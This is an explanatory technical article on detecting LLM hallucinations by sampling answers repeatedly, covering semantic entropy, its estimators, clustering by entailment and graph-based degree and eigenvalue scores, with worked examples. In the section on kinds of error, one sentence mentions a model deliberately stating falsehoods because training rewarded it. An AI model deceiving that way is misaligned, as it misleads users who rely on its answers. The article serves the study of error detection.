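# Detecting LLM hallucinations by sampling: semantic entropy and graph-based consistency measures

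## Made-up answers and what repeated sampling can show

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text even on subjects that their training data barely covered or left out. Some of that text is false or unfounded, which researchers call hallucination. Sampling-based methods detect some hallucinations by asking the model the same question several times, comparing the meanings of the answers, and scoring how much they disagree. A high score means the answer may be unreliable.

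Much of this work goes back to two papers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over groups of answers that share a meaning. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) treated the answers as nodes in a graph, with stronger links between more similar answers, and computed several scores from the graph's structure.

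### Hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" now commonly means fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) cite an older definition, content "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and note that the term has since spread to a vast array of failures. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose narrowing it to output that conflicts with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the text in the prompt (intrinsic). In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so they classify it as a factual error rather than a hallucination.

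Farquhar and colleagues instead define one kind of failure, confabulation, by its behaviour. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random choices. In their example, an LLM asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein, even though the instructions are identical.

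In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. A person's birthday can't be inferred from patterns in the data, so a model that has not memorised the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. They argue that later training does not remove the guessing, because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

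Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition other errors that look the same to a reader but have different causes. One cause is a misconception in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to draw out popular falsehoods, and GPT-3 answered one by saying that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The training text makes this false answer likely, so the model will tend to repeat it when asked again. A model may also deceive deliberately, stating something false because its training rewarded it for doing so. Other errors come from systematic faults of reasoning, where the model never learned a working method. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643.

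The causes are easier to separate in theory than in a set of samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and every reply was 2 or 3. The replies varied, as confabulations do, but none was right, which suggests an underlying, lasting weakness with spelling. A sampling method detects only the variation and cannot detect an error that repeats in every sample.

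### How a model samples text

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the network assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

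$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The user can reshape the distribution before the draw. The main control is the temperature $T$, which divides every raw score $z_i$ before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with raw scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as $T$ grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. Two further settings cut off the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. The sampler then draws one of the remaining tokens at random, so a new seed can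 produce a different answer from the same model and prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1 with $k$ = 50 and $p$ = 0.9, varying only the seed. They take one more answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and mark only that answer right or wrong. At temperature zero every sample is the same, so there is no disagreement to measure, a limitation that Lin and colleagues acknowledge for all the scores in *Generating with Confidence*. The evidence is less settled for settings between the extremes. Kuhn and colleagues found that the temperature and the sampling method can affect performance significantly, while Farquhar and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier authors, did not find their version particularly sensitive to such details.

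### One meaning in many wordings

The obvious measure of disagreement is entropy, a standard quantity from information theory. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Computing entropy over text requires deciding which answers count as the same outcome. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, which reflects real uncertainty about the city. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" and the probabilities stay the same, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Merging the two wordings before the calculation gives the semantic entropy, which is 0.33.

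Full sentences make the problem worse because the same idea can be worded in many ways. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B put refineries and power plants under the industrial sector of construction in all three samples, but worded each one differently. Entropy over strings wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation, and semantic entropy did not.

### From samples to a decision

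The methods all sample several answers to one question, compare them in pairs by meaning, and combine the comparisons into an uncertainty score. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) presents the graph-based scores as variations on this scheme that differ in how they analyse the table of similarities. Whoever runs the system decides how to use the score. The system can give the answer if the score is below some threshold, and otherwise refuse, look the matter up or pass the question to a person.

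Most of these methods make the comparison with an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998" implies "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998". In the reverse direction, a good classifier returns "neutral", because the year does not determine the day. If the second sentence said 1999 instead, a good classifier would return "contradiction". The classifier assigns a probability to each of the three labels, and a method can use either the probabilities or only the most probable label.

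Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. They judge this with a classifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model DeBERTa, which is much smaller than the LLMs it checks. They give it the question along with each answer, because "Paris" is not a complete statement on its own. On 300 answers, it agreed with their hand labels 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage.

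Mistakes at this step can raise or lower the score. Farquhar and colleagues found the BSkyB case in their own data. The clustering separated answers with a full date from answers with only the year, so the entropy was high even though the year would have been enough. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake. When the question was what encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as having the same meaning, although the correct answer depends on the difference.

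A score can describe a question or a single answer. Suppose that ten samples on sotorasib name G12C eight times and G12D twice. The question has one uncertainty score, which reflects how much the ten answers vary. Each answer has its own confidence score, which is higher for G12C than for G12D because G12C agrees with most of the other samples. Lin and colleagues, in *Generating with Confidence*, write uncertainty as $U(x)$, a function of the question alone, and confidence as $C(x, s)$, which also depends on the answer $s$. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, point out that some papers use the two words interchangeably.

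Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. Black-box methods use only the generated text, so they work with commercial models that return nothing else. White-box methods also need token probabilities or the network's internal states. The original form of semantic entropy is white-box because it uses the probability of each sampled answer. The graph-based scores are black-box, since the only probabilities they use come from a separate entailment model that the user runs. GPT-4's probabilities were not available when Farquhar and colleagues tested it, so they used a discrete variant of semantic entropy that counts the samples in each group.

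### How to tell whether a score works

To test a score, researchers run a model on questions with known answers and check whether wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Six invented results can illustrate the usual measures.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | yes |
| C | 0.3 | no |
| D | 0.6 | yes |
| E | 0.9 | no |
| F | 1.1 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. The wrong answers E and F each score above all three right answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. C, a wrong answer on which the samples largely agreed, scores above A and B but below D, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing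 would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Calculating AUROC requires labelling every answer right or wrong. When answers are graded on a scale, someone has to choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues argue that this choice has been so arbitrary that results from different papers are not comparable. The labels also cover every kind of error, including misconceptions, so Farquhar and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. This is plausible, but they have no separate labels for confabulations to check it against.

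A user who can decline to answer may care more about accuracy after rejection, which the program computes by discarding the answers with the highest scores first and measuring the accuracy of those it keeps. For comparison, the table also shows the accuracy under a perfect ordering, which discards all the wrong answers before any right one.

| Answers discarded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
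| Accuracy, ordered by score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, perfect order | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dip at three comes from discarding D, which was right. Averaging each row over all rejection rates gives the accuracy-rejection area (AUARC or AURAC in papers), which is 0.75 for the score and 0.81 for the perfect order. Discarding at random would leave accuracy at 0.50 on average.

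This area depends heavily on how accurate the model is before any answers are rejected. In *Generating with Confidence*, random rejection gave 87.4% for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, while even a perfect ordering could give only 23.3% for the older model OPT on Natural Questions, a harder dataset. An area is therefore hard to interpret without the random and perfect scores for the same model and dataset.

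The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) builds them in. It divides the score's gain over random rejection by the gain of a perfect ordering:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

For the six answers, the unrounded areas give 0.253/0.308, or 0.82. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Agnimo and colleagues compute PRR over all rejection rates, while *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50%, on the grounds that heavy rejection inflates the quality of what remains. Over the first four columns of the table, where at most three answers are discarded, the same score has a PRR of only 0.61.

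## How semantic entropy is computed

To estimate semantic entropy, a program sorts the sampled answers into semantic clusters (groups of answers with the same meaning) and computes the entropy of the clusters' probabilities. Sorting the answers correctly is harder than computing the entropy.

### Sampling the answers

The program stores each sampled answer and its token probabilities, if the model's provider returns them. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question in their main experiments and told the model to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence". Short answers suit the method because two paragraphs can agree on some claims and disagree on others, which makes it unclear whether to call them the same or different.

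The answers should be random draws from the model's own distribution $p(s \mid x)$, so that more probable answers appear more often. Beam search is one method that distorts these frequencies, because it extends only the few most probable partial answers at each step. When Kuhn and colleagues combined it with random sampling, the diversity of the answers, measured by how little their wording overlapped, fell from 0.490 to 0.258, and semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers slightly less well. Temperature also changes the distribution, so scores from different temperatures are not directly comparable.

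### Clustering by entailment in both directions

The clustering algorithm goes through the answers in order. The first answer starts a cluster. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster. For each comparison, it runs the entailment model twice, once to check whether the old answer implies the new one and once to check the reverse. In both runs, it places the question before each answer. If both runs return "entailment", the new answer joins the cluster. An answer that matches no cluster starts its own.

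Suppose that a model gives five answers when asked for the target of sotorasib, the cancer drug from the earlier example.

| Answer, in order | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "KRAS G12C." | nothing | starts the G12C cluster |
| "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C." | "KRAS G12C." | joins the G12C cluster |
| "It targets KRAS G12D." | "KRAS G12C." | starts the G12D cluster |
| "The G12C mutant of KRAS." | "KRAS G12C." | joins the G12C cluster |
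| "KRAS G12D." | "KRAS G12C.", then "It targets KRAS G12D." | joins the G12D cluster |

This takes five comparisons, while checking every pair would take ten. For ten answers, the algorithm needs nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if no two agree.

Comparing with one member per cluster is enough only if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that when A means the same as B, and B the same as C, A also means the same as C. True equivalence is transitive, but a classifier's outputs may not be. It may label A and B equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. All three answers then end up in one cluster if B comes first, but C gets its own cluster if A comes first, so the score depends on the order of the samples. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but found it caused no noticeable problem, because most of the cases they inspected were clear-cut.

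### From clusters to an entropy

The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

In the example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives

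$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 \approx 0.94.$$

The two wordings of Paris together have probability 0.9, so the entropy over meanings is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 \approx 0.33.$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Merging outcomes can lower an entropy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

This example lists every answer the model could give. A real model can produce too many different strings for anyone to add up the full probability of a meaning, so the program has to estimate the entropy from the sampled answers. There is more than one way to do this.

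### Length normalisation

An answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has probability 0.81 and a twenty-token answer has 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every step. Length normalisation removes this effect by replacing the product with the geometric mean of the $N$ token probabilities:

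$$\bar{p}(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Both answers then score 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues write that length normalisation has "little theoretical justification in the literature", but they use it because it worked in preliminary tests. Kuhn and colleagues interpret it as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. They point out that this assumption can fail when the reference answers are short, as in TriviaQA, because a long answer may then be a sign that the model is unsure. In their experiments, normalising had a large effect on CoQA, which has both short and long answers, and none on TriviaQA.

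The normalised values also do not behave like probabilities, because their sum over a cluster can exceed 1. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's answers to a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed. Three wordings of 4 July 1776 have normalised values of 0.793, 0.665 and 0.544. All three belong in one cluster, so its "probability" would be 2.0.

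### The 2023 and 2024 estimators

Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy by averaging $-\ln p$ over the set $C$ of clusters found in the samples:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

The idea is that entropy is the expected value of $-\ln p$, and the average over random draws estimates an expected value. Kuhn and colleagues called the estimator unbiased. It would be if each term came from a random draw of a meaning, so that a meaning with probability 0.9 supplied about nine terms in ten. The clustering step, however, lists each meaning once, however often the model gave it. In the Paris example, the formula averages one term for Paris and one for London:

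$$\frac{-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{2} = \frac{0.105 + 2.303}{2} \approx 1.20$$

The true value is 0.33, and the entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Averaging over ten draws, nine of Paris and one of London, would have given the correct value.

Aichberger and colleagues made this objection after reading the code behind the 2023 paper. The estimator in the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues avoids the problem by weighting each cluster by its probability. It also divides the cluster probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1:

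$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues say they divide because of length normalisation. Without the division, a cluster's value could exceed 1, in which case its logarithm would be positive and the cluster would subtract from the entropy. With the 2023 formula, the single cluster for 4 July 1776 would score $-\ln 2.0$, or −0.69, although entropy cannot be negative.

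The 2023 and 2024 formulas can give very different results for the five sotorasib answers. Suppose the three G12C answers have length-normalised values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the two G12D answers have 0.3 and 0.2. The clusters then sum to 1.5 and 0.5. The 2023 formula gives $-(\ln 1.5 + \ln 0.5)/2$, or 0.14. The 2024 formula first divides each sum by their total, 2, to get 0.75 and 0.25, and then gives 0.56.

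Error detection only requires ranking questions, which a biased estimator can still do well, so Aichberger and colleagues compared the 2023 estimator with a corrected one on the same kind of samples, using four sizes of the OPT model. The correction raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on CoQA and TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA it raised the AUROC from between 0.41 and 0.51, around or below chance, to between 0.78 and 0.90. Their corrected estimator differs slightly from the 2024 one because it normalises the weight outside the logarithm but not the probability inside it, which they report gave better results. The comparison therefore shows that the 2023 formula loses information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 2024 formula.

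Both versions are called "semantic entropy", so results from different papers may use different formulas. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the version with normalised cluster probabilities as standard.

### Discrete semantic entropy

If the provider returns no token probabilities, the program can count answers instead. For $M$ samples, of which $n_i$ fall in cluster $i$, discrete semantic entropy is

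$$\text{DSE}(x) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M} \ln \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

The five sotorasib answers split 3 to 2, so the score is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4)$, or 0.673 nats. If four answers had named G12C and one G12D, the score would be $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2)$, or 0.500. The code printed in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) does this calculation with one call to a standard library function.

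Five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so the score can take seven values. The table also gives the number of semantic sets (clusters), which is a simpler uncertainty score.

| Split of five answers | Number of semantic sets | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.673 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.950 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.055 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.332 |
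| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.609 |

The number of semantic sets is 2 whether the answers split 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, but the entropy differs. Neither score depends on which answer is correct, so four answers naming the wrong mutation and one naming the right one also give an entropy of 0.500.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities. They also state that the two converge as the number of samples grows. This is true of unnormalised probabilities, but length normalisation changes the weights of the clusters, and drawing more samples does not remove that difference.

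Counting sampled answers and adding up their probabilities have different weaknesses when samples are small. Aichberger and colleagues simulated a model with four possible answers, two for each of two meanings, and estimated the probabilities of the meanings in 200 runs. With few samples, adding up probabilities was more biased than counting, because it leaves out any answer that has not yet appeared, but its results soon varied much less from run to run. Once all four answers have appeared, the sums are exact, while the counts still fluctuate. McCabe and colleagues found that the discrete score, which uses counts, underestimates entropy on average at the usual sample sizes, because ten draws often miss the rarer meanings.

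### What clustering errors do to the score

All three formulas take the clusters as given. Discrete semantic entropy rises if the classifier splits answers that mean the same thing and falls if it merges answers that differ. A single mistake can change the score substantially. If all the answers agree but the classifier wrongly puts one in its own cluster, the score rises from 0 to 0.500 with five samples, or to 0.325 with ten.

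Kuhn and colleagues measured 92.7% agreement with hand labels on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in their appendix). Errors can still add up, because the algorithm makes at least nine comparisons to sort ten answers. If each comparison had a 7.3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, at least one mistake would occur in about half of all questions. The real share is probably lower, because many samples repeat the same wording and are easy to match.

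The classifier's accuracy also depends on the text it compares. At a temperature of 1.5, many of the answers in the same study were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 100 of the classifier's decisions on such answers and found only 61% correct.

Requiring entailment in both directions is likely to wrongly separate answers when one contains more detail than another. This happened with the BSkyB launch date. Of the three samples that Farquhar and colleagues print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. Semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation, while ordinary entropy over the wordings, which usually does worse, did not.

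Invented details can have the same effect. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes samples that almost all named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but several added false claims about its region or history. The short answers did not imply those claims, so the entropy was close to its maximum. The paper's fix was to extract the bare answer from each sample before clustering. This corrects the score for the question asked, but it also hides the details the model made up.

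Another remedy is to loosen the test. For claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) takes the higher of the two entailment probabilities, arguing that answers with the same relevant content belong together even if one adds information. Either test would group the BSkyB year and date together.

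The looser test makes the transitivity problem worse, however. Suppose that three samples give the launch as "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". Each full date implies the year, but the dates contradict each other. With the test for biographies, the clusters depend on which answer comes first:

| Test | First answer | Clusters | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment both ways | any | three | 1.099 |
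| Looser test | "1998" | one | 0 |
| Looser test | "1 October 1998" | two | 0.637 |

A score of 0 is right if the user wanted the year, but it hides a disagreement if the user wanted the day. The question is the entailment model's only source of information about how precise the answer needs to be.

Putting the question before each answer is supposed to supply that context, but it can also cause errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* reports that a "Question: ... Answer: ..." wrapper lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, because the classifier's training data contained nothing like it. Removing the wrapper solved the problem. This finding comes from a debugging log entry without measurements. Kuhn and colleagues join the question and answer without such labels. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few samples, still includes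 the question but removes the instruction to answer in one brief sentence, since it doesn't affect the meaning.

### An entailment model or an LLM as the judge

A general-purpose LLM can replace the entailment model. The program gives it the question and two answers and tells it to reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Farquhar and colleagues tried both options. For sentence-length answers they used GPT-3.5, which agreed well with human raters. For the biographies they used DeBERTa, the smaller model trained for entailment, because it gave a higher AUROC on their training examples. DeBERTa missed slightly more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, so they combined it with the looser test.

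Newer evidence on this choice is inconclusive. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had three people each judge 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical puzzles, deciding whether one step implied the other. A DeBERTa model matched the human labels best among the candidates, so the study used it for clustering. The sample is small, and the texts are steps in a plan rather than factual answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) used DeBERTa for question answering but switched to an LLM, Mistral Nemo, when the texts to compare were continuations of an unfinished sentence. Entailment models are trained on complete sentences, so they may be unreliable on fragments.

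*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked how accurately a large DeBERTa model clustered answers to 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, with ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.5 judged whether each cluster held a single meaning and whether different clusters held different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its judgments by hand. They estimated clustering accuracy at 94%. Most errors came from putting long-winded refusals into separate clusters when they were all different wordings of "I don't know."

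Such splits raise the score on questions the model has in effect declined to answer, so they may do little harm if the aim is to flag unreliable answers. Farquhar and colleagues raise it deliberately in their biography experiment, setting the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown".

Wrong merges are the more dangerous error because they can make a confabulation look like agreement. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Of these merges, 8% were clearly wrong. An audit of merged pairs cannot detect wrong splits, so this figure is not comparable with the 94%.

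There is less direct evidence for LLM judges than citations suggest. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an LLM to form its clusters and justifies this by citing audits that found LLM judges about 94% accurate, with errors mainly on verbose refusals. Both details match the Natural Questions audit, which appears to be the source. If so, the 94% is DeBERTa's accuracy, since Claude only checked the clusters that DeBERTa had formed.

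## How the eigenvalue, degree and eccentricity scores are computed

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues point out that many pairs fall somewhere in between. In their example question about Zeus, the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor entirely different. A clustering program must either group them, which hides the difference, or separate them, which treats them as no closer than "Olympia" and "Egypt".

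The method of Lin and colleagues samples $m$ answers and gives every pair a similarity between 0 and 1, keeping the intermediate values. These similarities become the edge weights of a similarity graph whose nodes are the answers. The eigenvalue score estimates how many different meanings the answers express. The degree score is the average dissimilarity between answers, and the eccentricity score measures how far the answers spread around a common centre.

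### The number of semantic sets

The starting point is a simpler score, the number of semantic sets. As Vashurin and colleagues describe it, the program puts each answer in its own set, then goes through all the pairs and merges two answers if the entailment model assigns a higher probability to entailment than to contradiction in both directions.

This rule is more lenient than the clustering rule for semantic entropy because it ignores the "neutral" label. For example, if the classifier assigns 0.15 to entailment, 0.80 to neutral and 0.05 to contradiction in both directions, semantic entropy keeps the two answers apart because "neutral" is the most probable label, while this rule merges them. The two methods can therefore produce different numbers of meanings from the same samples.

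Vashurin and colleagues list two limitations of the count. It can only be a whole number and, like the clustering for semantic entropy, it assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive. The three graph-based scores avoid both limitations by using the similarities directly.

### Measuring the similarity of two answers

Lin and colleagues use three measures of similarity. The cheapest is Jaccard similarity, which treats each answer as a set of words and divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two answers together:

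$$a_{\text{Jaccard}}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{|s_i \cap s_j|}{|s_i \cup s_j|}$$

This measure of word overlap is crude and can score two answers that disagree higher than two that agree. Of the five answers about the cancer drug sotorasib, three name the mutation G12C and two name G12D. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" name different mutations but share one of their three distinct words, so their similarity is 0.33. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "The G12C mutant of KRAS" name the same target but share only two of their seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.29.

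The other two measures use the probabilities from an entailment model. One is the probability that the first answer implies the second, and the other is one minus the probability that they contradict each other:

$$a_{\text{entail}}(s_i, s_j) = p_{\text{entail}}(s_i, s_j), \qquad a_{\text{contra}}(s_i, s_j) = 1 - p_{\text{contra}}(s_i, s_j)$$

Entailment has a direction, but a graph with undirected edges needs one number per pair, so the program averages the two directions:

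$$w_{ij} = \frac{a(s_i, s_j) + a(s_j, s_i)}{2}$$

With a perfect classifier, "1 October 1998" and "1998" would have an entailment similarity of (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. The average indicates a partial match but no longer shows which answer is more detailed.

### The degree score

The similarities form a table $W$ with one row and one column per answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the classifier is perfect and gives 1 to sotorasib answers that name the same mutation and 0 to the others. With the three G12C answers listed first, the table is

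$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The degree of an answer is the sum of its row, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. It measures how much support the answer has among the samples, including itself. Each G12C answer has degree 3 and each G12D answer has degree 2. The degree matrix $D$ has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

An answer that matched all $m$ samples would have degree $m$, so $m - d_i$ measures how much the others disagree with it. The degree score adds up these shortfalls and divides by the number of entries in the table:

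$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = \frac{\text{trace}(mI - D)}{m^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the sotorasib answers, the shortfalls are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 12 and give 12/25, or 0.48. If four answers named G12C and one named G12D, the shortfalls would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which give 8/25, or 0.32.

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the degree score is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the samples, with replacement, differ in meaning. An answer drawn twice always matches itself, so the score cannot reach 1. Five answers with five different meanings score 0.80, and ten answers with ten different meanings score 0.90, so a threshold set for ten samples does not carry over to five.

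The degree also gives a confidence score for one particular answer:

$$C_{\text{Deg}}(x, s_j) = \frac{d_j}{m}$$

Each G12C answer has a confidence of 0.6, and each G12D answer has a confidence of 0.4. The question's uncertainty is one minus the average confidence across all the answers.

Word overlap weakens this signal. Jaccard similarity, ignoring capitals and punctuation, gives the five wordings from the previous section a degree score of 0.56. Replacing G12D with G12C in the two answers that name it makes all five answers agree, but the score falls only to 0.40. A perfect classifier would give a score of 0.48 before the change and 0 after it.

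### The Laplacian and the eigenvalue score

The remaining two scores use the graph Laplacian, a matrix that shows how easily a graph splits into groups. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, warns that different writers give the name to different matrices. Lin and colleagues use the symmetric normalised version:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

This formula divides each similarity $w_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ and subtracts the resulting matrix from the identity matrix. The entry for two different G12C answers is $-1/\sqrt{3 \times 3} = -1/3$, and each diagonal entry in that group is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. The G12D group has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of −1/2. All entries between the groups are zero.

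An eigenvector $u$ of $L$ is a list of numbers, one per answer and not all zero, for which $Lu = \lambda u$. Multiplying $u$ by $L$ only rescales it, and the scaling factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Here, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, because multiplying it by the first row of $L$ gives 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 and the other rows also give 0. The list (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) also has eigenvalue 0, and the other three eigenvalues are all 1.

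There are two zero eigenvalues because there are two groups. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components, which are sets of nodes that can reach one another along edges but have no edge to the rest of the graph. Lin and colleagues rely on this theorem, and von Luxburg proves it.

The proof starts from an identity for an eigenvector $u$ of length 1:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \left( \frac{u_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{u_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right)^2$$

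No term in this sum can be negative, so if $\lambda$ is zero, every term must be zero. Then $u_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ is equal for any two answers joined by an edge, and so it is constant within each connected component. The constant can differ between components, so the number of independent solutions equals the number of components.

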